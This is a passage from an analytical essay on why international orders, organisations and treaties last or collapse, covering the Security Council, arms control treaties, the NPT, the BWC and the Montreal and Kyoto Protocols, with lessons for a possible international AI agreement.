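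More flexible rules might not have saved the interwar order. Powell observes that Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, and that Britain decided to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Flexible rules can satisfy a government that wants a somewhat larger share of the benefits of an order, but Hitler wanted to replace the order.

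### The Security Council

The United Nations Charter of 1945 names five permanent members of the Security Council: Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each can veto any decision that is not procedural. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including all five.

Britain and France have since lost their empires, while Germany, Japan and India have become major powers without permanent seats. The only amendment to the Council's membership, in 1965, enlarged it from 11 to 15 by adding temporary seats. The People's Republic of China took over the permanent seat held by the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, both without an amendment. The Charter also put a general review conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time but never has.

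The Council has survived with this outdated list of permanent members for eight decades. The veto probably helps, because a powerful member can block a decision that it might otherwise defy or leave over. But the veto also means that the Council seldom restrains the five. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine, and the voting rule has held up much better than the Charter's ban on aggression. The Council also deserves little credit for the absence of a world war since 1945, because nuclear weapons made such a war so destructive that hardly any shift in power would justify starting one.

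### Can the strong bind themselves?

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) treats the collapse of international orders as part of a cycle. A dominant state sets up rules that suit it. Over time, defending those rules becomes more expensive, the state's technology spreads, and other states grow faster. Eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power. In the past, the winners of a great war have usually written the next set.

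John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is more hopeful. A state that has just won a major war can accept rules that limit its own power and give weaker states a say, so that they have less to fear from it and less reason to resist. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an order that may outlast its superiority. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, with its alliances and economic institutions.

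Gilpin and Ikenberry disagree about whether rules can restrain a state strong enough to ignore them. The interwar years fit Gilpin's account, but they did not test Ikenberry's remedy, because the United States never joined the League. The end of the Cold War fits Gilpin's account less well, because the Soviet order collapsed without a great-power war. The Warsaw Pact's members voted to dissolve it in 1991, while NATO expanded. But American power was still growing relative to its rivals', so NATO's survival is weak evidence of what happens when the leading state declines. The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are harder for Ikenberry to explain, since they suggest that self-restraint depends on who is in office.

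Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise has to exceed what a much more powerful America could gain, and ordinary damage to its reputation may be too small. Governments and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise may not last. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain of an American lead, and easier if they doubt it.

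### Organisations that lost their patrons

Gilpin's view implies that a rising power will destroy organisations that favour its rivals. The European Commission of the Danube ended this way. In November 1936 Germany renounced the European river commissions, complaining that the victors of the First World War had dictated the terms, and in 1940 it declared the Danube commission dissolved. When the Allies tried to revive it in 1948, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the countries on the river. It secured a new convention without the Western powers, and free navigation soon declined. Germany had renounced the Rhine commission too, but the Western allies controlled that river after the war, and the commission still operates.

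A rising group can also overturn an organisation in peacetime. The International Copyright Organization, founded in 1952, had 14 members on four continents and did fairly technical work. Newly independent countries were mostly book importers and wanted cheaper access to books. A compromise in 1967 failed because many exporting countries would not sign it and the importers found it too weak. After further negotiations, the new World Intellectual Property Organization took over in 1971, and the older body disappeared.

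The Bank for International Settlements also survived, though it seemed much less likely to. Seven states founded it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's First World War reparations, which ended two years later. It then helped Germany during the Second World War, and the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 called for its liquidation. But the bank earned its own income, and its second official task, cooperation between central banks, was still useful. European central bankers lobbied for it, and in 1948 it agreed to hand over gold that Germany had looted, and the Allies dropped the plan to close it.

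A commission that ran a lighthouse in Tangier survived two world wars with members on opposite sides, then quickly fell apart in 1958 after Morocco became independent. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes from these cases that financial independence helps an organisation survive, although the Danube commission had it and still did not survive. Independent income can keep an organisation running through a crisis, but it offers little protection against a state that controls the territory where the organisation works. She chose the cases partly because they were surprising, so they are more useful for identifying why organisations die than for estimating how common each cause is.

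### Shares and votes in an AI agreement

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI could shift power very quickly and create widespread uncertainty about the size of the shift. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable measure of an AI system's military value. If AI threatened a country's nuclear deterrent, it would also remove much of the protection that destructive weapons give to agreements. Fearon doubts that even a superhuman AI could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

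The lead in AI could also belong to a company that has not signed any agreement. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments may not distinguish between such a company and its home state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

Suppose two AI powers start with equal computing power, and one doubles its stock every six months while the other takes a year. After one year, the faster side has twice as much as the slower side. Two economies that start at equal size and grow at 3% and 2% a year would need 71 years to reach the same ratio. The table compares the faster side's actual share of computing power with its share of votes under two rules, one that keeps votes equal and one that resets them each year using the previous year's data.

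| Years after signing | Real share of computing power | Votes if fixed | Votes under a yearly formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 94% |

Fixed shares become outdated very quickly when power shifts this fast, and proposals for an AGI project with fixed voting weights would have the same problem. The faster-growing side would soon have far more to gain by leaving than by staying under those weights. But fixed shares reassure the slower-growing side for as long as the faster-growing side respects them.

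A formula removes the rising side's grievance, but it automatically reduces the declining side's influence as its power falls, which is the loss that the declining side fought to avoid in the two-period example. If votes follow computing power, the formula also rewards both sides for stockpiling chips. Basing votes partly on population would weaken that incentive, but votes would then match power less closely. Someone also has to apply the formula. The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' shares at least every five years with the help of a formula, but any change requires 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16%, can block any change. A reform that the members agreed in 2010 took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

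Scheduled renegotiation can take account of things that no formula measures. If the talks fail, keeping the old terms favours the declining side, as in the Security Council, while letting them lapse favours the rising one. A five-year interval would be far too long in the example above. The members could reopen the terms whenever measured shares had moved by ten percentage points, which would first happen after about seven months, but frequent talks would give each side more chances to threaten to leave.

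None of these three designs stops the declining side from acting early. One way to prevent this is to guarantee that side something the rising side cannot later take back. In the two-period example, a guarantee worth 0.07, the gap between 1.37 and 1.44, would keep the peace. Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantees" to mean steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to destroy its rivals, but the technical versions they discuss are speculative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), however, argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

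Doubt about whether power will shift helps prevent war more than one might expect. In the model, a declining state that is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 or stay at 0.8 prefers war only if it considers the fall more than 84% likely. If the fall would be to zero, the threshold is 53%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the chance that the only country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50%. A government that shared this estimate and was sure that its rival would develop superintelligence first would be close to preferring war. It would prefer war if it valued its survival more than the prize in the model.

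The members could also slow the shift, for instance by capping how much computing power each may add in a year. In the three-period example, spreading the same fall over two steps prevented war. But a cap would not stop a lead that came from better algorithms, which are much harder for a rival to observe than data centres.

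## Historical cases: arms control treaties that lasted and treaties that ended

A treaty that capped each side's computing power would be a form of arms control, in which rivals agree to limit weapons they could otherwise build. The Washington Naval Treaty was an early example, and since the 1960s states have made many arms control treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles, and START I and its successor New START capped long-range nuclear forces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons for all its members.

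| Treaty | Years in force | Parties | Verification | Notice needed to leave | How it ended or stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 (30) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Satellites and other remote means | Six months | United States left |
| INF | 1988–2019 (31) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Satellites, plus on-site inspections until 2001 | Six months | United States left, accusing Russia of a breach |
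| START I | 1994–2009 (15) | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Satellites, inspections, data exchange | Six months | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 (15) | United States, Russia | Satellites, data exchange until 2023, inspections until 2020 | Three months | Expired |
| NPT | Since 1970 (56) | 191, counting North Korea | Inspections in members without nuclear weapons | Three months | In force |
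| BWC | Since 1975 (51) | Nearly 190 | None | Three months | In force |

All six treaties let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the exit clauses do not explain why only two lasted. The two that lasted both have almost every country as a member, but one has a large international inspectorate and the other has no inspectors.

### The ABM Treaty: a lawful exit

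The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences would feed an arms race, because if one side could shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other would build more. The treaty therefore limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. A joint commission discussed complaints.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. Soviet officials defended the radar for years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty also survived an attempt at what the literature on institutional change calls conversion. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's government announced a new reading that would have let it test missile defences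 in space. Leading senators objected, and Bill Clinton's government dropped the new reading in 1993.

By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and George W. Bush's government worried more about North Korea and Iran, which had so few missiles that a modest defence might stop them. Russia would not agree to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow such a defence. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask the Senate before withdrawing, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House of Representatives challenging the withdrawal.

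The United States faced few consequences at first for withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake and abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, but he signed a new arms treaty with Bush three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. In 2018 he unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. A penalty that arrives after 16 years is a poor deterrent, because at an annual discount factor of 0.9 it counts for about 19% as much as the same penalty today, and it falls on a different president.

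### The end of US–Russian limits

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to deploy missiles of the same range.

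China again became an issue as New START approached its end. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, and the parties extended it in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, though both governments said they would respect the caps. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely on the other's word and on satellites to judge compliance.

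New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia replied that Britain and France should be covered too. China, which has a little over 600 warheads, has refused to take part. The United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so China has less incentive to accept limits, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

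The US and Russian governments agreed in February that talks were urgent. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman was still saying that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any arms limits.

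In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China pledge to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count launchers, so the pledge would require no cuts or inspections. Lewis presents it as a way to gain time, since it would not limit warheads or stop China from approaching parity. By the logic of Barrett's models, the pledge would be easy to join because it requires so little.

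Some less ambitious agreements have outlived the weapons caps. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches. These measures don't require either side to give up weapons, and both sides benefit from avoiding a false alarm.

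### The NPT: extended for ever

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a term of 25 years. It required a conference in 1995 to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many countries without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because the chance that the treaty would lapse gave them some leverage over the five nuclear members, which had promised to pursue disarmament. The United States and its allies gathered a majority for indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the nuclear members accepted stronger reviews every five years, a 1996 target for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

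The countries that gave up their leverage got less than they hoped for. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but some of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. The Middle East zone has not been created, and a dispute about it kept the 2015 review conference from reaching agreement.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that its account of its plutonium did not match their findings. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only the one remaining day of notice applied. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

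North Korea is the only member to have left the NPT, and the treaty survived, whereas a treaty with two parties would have ended. The NPT has had one exit in more than 8,000 country-years of membership, compared with two in about 120 for the ABM and INF treaties together. Most NPT members have never tried to build a bomb, though, so their staying is weak evidence of restraint. It matters more that South Korea and Japan stayed after their neighbour left. Both could have built weapons, but they had American protection, and each would have lost by starting a regional race.

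The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the conference's Vietnamese chair, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the three conferences and argues that reviews should not focus on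 such issues.

Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that, by the time the talks failed, the final draft no longer called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and no longer mentioned concern about North Korea's nuclear programme.

None of these failures ended the treaty, because since 1995 its survival has not depended on a conference. If the members had chosen another 25-year term instead, the treaty would have come up for renewal in 2020. Renewal might well have succeeded, since it would have needed only a majority rather than the consensus required for a final document. Even so, opponents would have had a date to organise around, and every government with a grievance could have demanded concessions in return for its vote.

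### The BWC: in force and ignored

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Part of the programme was inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

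In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove one, because the convention does not provide for inspections. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

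Western governments thus took about 14 years to understand the breach. In the repeated game described earlier, with a temptation of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint fails if a breach stays hidden for more than six years. Yet the United States did not resume making biological weapons. Richard Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The convention therefore required most members to give up weapons they did not much want.

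A government that violates a treaty in secret also has good reason to preserve it, because the treaty restrains everyone else. The Soviet Union, for example, gained more by staying in a treaty it was secretly violating than it could have by leaving.

### What the comparative studies find

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) combined case studies with a dataset of 43 negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010. Negotiators often limit an agreement's scope and duration to reduce the risk of a bad deal. Nelson found that these limits make agreements easier to reach but less durable. Agreements lasted longer when they had a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as information exchanges, which kept reassuring the parties as conditions changed.

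Nelson's main example of success was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had intrusive inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew completely in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended the treaty too. The dataset also includes failed talks, so fewer than 43 agreements provide evidence about how long agreements last.

Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about verification. Budlong looked for conditions that are necessary for an agreement to last (long-lived agreements have them) or sufficient (agreements that have them last). Having at least one nuclear-armed member and having no mechanism for transferring technology were both necessary. Having a body to settle disputes and having no verification regime were each sufficient but not necessary. Budlong suggests that there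 may be an ideal level of verification.

The BWC illustrates another possible reason for this result. Verification produces evidence of breaches, which gives a dissatisfied party grounds to leave, as with the INF Treaty. Without inspectors, a treaty can last for decades while a member violates it. States may also omit verification from treaties that require little of them. Budlong measured longevity and explicitly made no claim about compliance, so the finding is compatible with verification making treaties both shorter-lived and more effective.

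A comparison of 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe since the First World War examined whether they succeeded or failed, not how long they lasted. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with each outcome. The four features were rivalry between great powers, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas, and delegation of some authority to a third party. Agreements between rival great powers tended to fail when they set limits on national forces or delegated no authority to a third party. The comparison did not confirm that delegation leads to success.

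The evidence on outside bodies is mixed. Budlong found that having a dispute body was enough for a treaty to last a long time. Among the European agreements, lacking an outside body was a warning sign, but having one did not guarantee that an agreement would last. The two measures also differ, because a commission made up of the parties themselves can settle disputes without a third party.

All these samples are very small. Four features that are each present or absent can occur in 16 combinations, so 22 agreements provide fewer than 1.5 cases per combination on average. The cases are also not independent, because negotiators copied earlier treaties and one political change, such as the collapse of the Soviet bloc, can undermine several treaties at once.

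### When inspection is itself a threat

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) suggests why states might leave verification out of a treaty they would like to see enforced. It argues that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the base is, what it holds and how well guarded it is. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states keep arming, even if both would prefer a verified limit.

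Suppose an agreement is worth 15 to a state, and the state loses 4 in security for every tenth of its military sites that it opens to inspectors. If inspectors need to see 30% of the sites to deter cheating, the state loses 12 and the agreement is worth having. If cheating becomes easier to hide and inspectors need to see 50%, the loss rises to 20 and the state refuses, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

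Coe and Vaynman support this with evidence from the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's leaders feared that inspectors would help the United States attack them, and press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The argument also fits the nuclear treaties of 1972. Satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering a base, and each superpower had submarines that the other could not find, so revealing its silos did not leave it defenceless.

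The same problem helps explain why the BWC still has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol to add them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. Critics thought the United States exaggerated the danger, and outsiders cannot easily tell a real security concern from an excuse.

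Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into several of its nuclear sites since the United States bombed them in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). In a statement quoted in Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, members of parliament called supervision "a tool for identifying and targeting" the country's sources of power. That claim is hard to verify, and Western intelligence had found one of the bombed sites, Fordow, before inspectors saw it. But a government that believes the claim may shut inspectors out whether or not it is true. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called for a discussion of leaving the NPT. Iran's foreign ministry later replied that it knew of no decision to leave and that Iran still considered itself bound by the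 treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

There are too few treaties to separate the causes of survival cleanly. The number of parties probably matters most for whether a treaty survives an exit, but the parties that count are those that could do serious damage by leaving. If only two or three countries can train the most dangerous AI models, a treaty with 190 members would still lose most of its value when one of them left.

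The lesson about benefits to members applies more directly to AI. NPT members get their neighbours' restraint and a right to peaceful nuclear technology, whereas by 2001 the ABM Treaty offered the United States little it still wanted. An AI treaty that only forbids things would be vulnerable to the same change of mind, so benefits reserved for members could help attract states at the start and keep them in when governments change.

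Methods for verifying arms control treaties carry over only partly to AI. Missiles need silos, submarines or large vehicles, and governments can count many of these by satellite. Large data centres are also visible from space, so a limit on computing power could work somewhat like a limit on launchers. However, satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is running a weather forecast or a banned training run. AI is closer to biology in this respect, since the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors who examined the computations closely enough to tell the difference might also see trade secrets and military work, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

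Some breaches are even harder to find when they involve software. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could watch crews destroy a missile and be sure it was gone, but a developer could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. A rule against possessing a certain model would therefore be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. A rule about large training runs should be easier to verify, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity.

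Countries could also act faster after leaving an AI agreement than after leaving a missile treaty. The United States put its first new interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, two years after the ABM Treaty ended. A developer that already had the chips could begin a previously banned training run on the day its country's notice expired, so the notice periods in the table would give other countries far less warning than they did with missiles.

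New technology is less likely to make a broadly worded ban obsolete. The BWC covers biological agents of any origin or method of production if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification, so it still applied after the arrival of genetic engineering. By contrast, New START's limits covered particular kinds of launcher, and American officials complained that they left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. But broad wording, like a duty to take "adequate precautions", lets members argue about whether anyone has broken the rule. Under an equally broad AI treaty, a company or an army could say that its new model was only for defence.

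## Historical cases: the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol

A treaty's precise limits can stay current if its members can change them quickly. Members of the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, have updated its limits this way for almost four decades. The treaty restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The treaty has 198 members, none has left, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it bans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had almost as many members but did not last nearly as well.

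### How the Montreal Protocol works

At first the Montreal Protocol required fairly little. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got ten extra years. According to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express, Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who then ran the UN's environment programme, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

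The parties made these changes through a procedure called adjustment, which tightens the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal, provided that this majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the other parties. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. For example, the United Nations' official notice to the parties, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), shows that adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for everyone on 5 August 1996. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, but objectors bargain knowing that they could lose a vote.

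Adding a new chemical is slower. It requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels report to the parties before negotiations. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another, which includes many engineers from industry, assesses whether substitutes are ready and how much they cost. Since 1990 the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries pay into, has covered the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without such help.

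### Why joining pays once others have joined

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the treaty also bars parties from importing CFCs from non-parties or exporting CFCs to them. Parties can extend the import ban to products that contain CFCs, and a non-party that proves it is complying anyway can get an exemption.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and giving up CFCs costs each of them 10. Members and non-members of the treaty cannot trade the restricted goods with each other, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.25. A country decides whether to join by comparing its losses inside and outside the treaty.

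| Other countries in the treaty | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.00 | 29.75 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 22.25 |
| 70 | 17.50 | 17.25 |
| 99 | 24.75 | 10.00 |

A country gains by joining once 70 others have joined, and each new member after that makes joining more attractive to the rest. In Barrett's basic model, by contrast, outsiders lose nothing by staying out, and the treaty stays small. But a treaty with no members is also stable in the present example, so something has to get membership past the threshold of 70. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption, so the bans applied to a large market from the start. The fund also helped. If it pays 8 of the 10 units that a country loses by giving up CFCs, the threshold falls from 70 to 54.

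The parties have rarely had to enforce the bans, because almost every country joined. This is what the model predicts for a successful threat, but it also makes the effect of the bans hard to separate from the effect of the money.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. India, for example, must freeze its use of HFCs in 2028, then cut it by 10% in 2032 and 85% by 2047, according to *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (The Indian Express, 2026).

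By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The United States did so in 2022, although it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Parties to the amendment will have to ban trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it, but only from 2033. An adjustment can bind all parties in eight months, whereas the extension to HFCs took almost ten years from proposal to entry into force and still doesn't bind them all.

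Funding has become a point of dispute. The parties put a record $965 million into the fund for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the technical panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. It also reported that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that the United States had repeatedly called the previous budget too high. The large carry-over gives that complaint some support. Still, the new budget is at most 57% of the estimated need, and developing countries accepted their HFC schedules expecting help.

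### The CFC-11 episode

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to produce insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere should then have fallen faster each year, but from about 2013 it fell more slowly. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions in 2014–2016 had been 25% above their 2002–2012 average, probably because somebody was making the gas again.

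Scientists estimate global emissions from measurements at 13 remote sites and from the known rate at which the gas breaks down. To find the source, they used stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up polluted air from the mainland, and traced that air back with wind data. At least 40–60% of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

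| Period | Global emissions | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure includes 2018) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each global figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but much of that uncertainty affects all the years alike, so the changes between years are more reliable than the figures themselves. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated a fall of 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in one year. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global decline, and nobody has identified where the rest came from.

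Some Chinese companies had used CFC-11 because the legal alternatives were more expensive, according to Dialogue Earth. Chinese officials had been looking for such companies, without much success. China Daily reported that between 2010 and mid-2018 officials found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues' estimates imply unreported production of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

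After the discovery, inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018. The following year they monitored all 16 makers of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, around the clock, according to China's State Council's *Environmental authority promises stronger fight against ozone depletion*. In the first prosecution, a court fined a company about $100,000 and confiscated another $200,000 in profits, EIA reported. Fines of that size would hardly deter an industry this large. Monitoring the raw material's makers probably did more, since 16 plants are much easier to watch than every foam factory in China.

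CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the rise in CFC-11 emissions from China the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. It came to light 31 years after the treaty was signed, and emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year. This shows that enforcement can work decades after a treaty begins. The measuring stations did not need China's permission, and they avoided the risk of inspectors learning military secrets. Every government had access to the same evidence, so denial would have been difficult.

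However, the offenders were companies, and China's government had reasons to stop them. It received money from the fund and wanted to keep its record of compliance. A government that was itself breaking the treaty, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, might have ignored the evidence. Detection was also slow, and the breach lasted five or six years. In the repeated game, a delay that long could make cheating worthwhile unless the gain was small.

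Other emissions remain unexplained. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another gas that damages the ozone layer, rose between 2017 and 2021, but *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not identify the source because most of the world is too far from a suitable monitoring station. Atmospheric measurements also imply 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, than reports and estimates can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). This gap dates from around 2015, when an international market that had paid factories to destroy the gas ended, although the technical panel calls any link speculative.

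The main monitoring networks also depend on the research budgets of a few governments. For 2026, the parties set aside at most $100,000 of the treaty's money for extra monitoring. A US budget cut could therefore weaken enforcement without any change to the treaty.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol gave 37 industrial countries and the European Community individual limits on greenhouse gas emissions. On average, they had to cut their 2008–2012 emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits. In July 1997, before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

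The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 million tonnes in the next period and could not sell emissions permits in the meantime. But countries negotiated their own targets for the next period, so the country could ask for a target 130 million tonnes looser. It could also refuse a new target or withdraw from the protocol.

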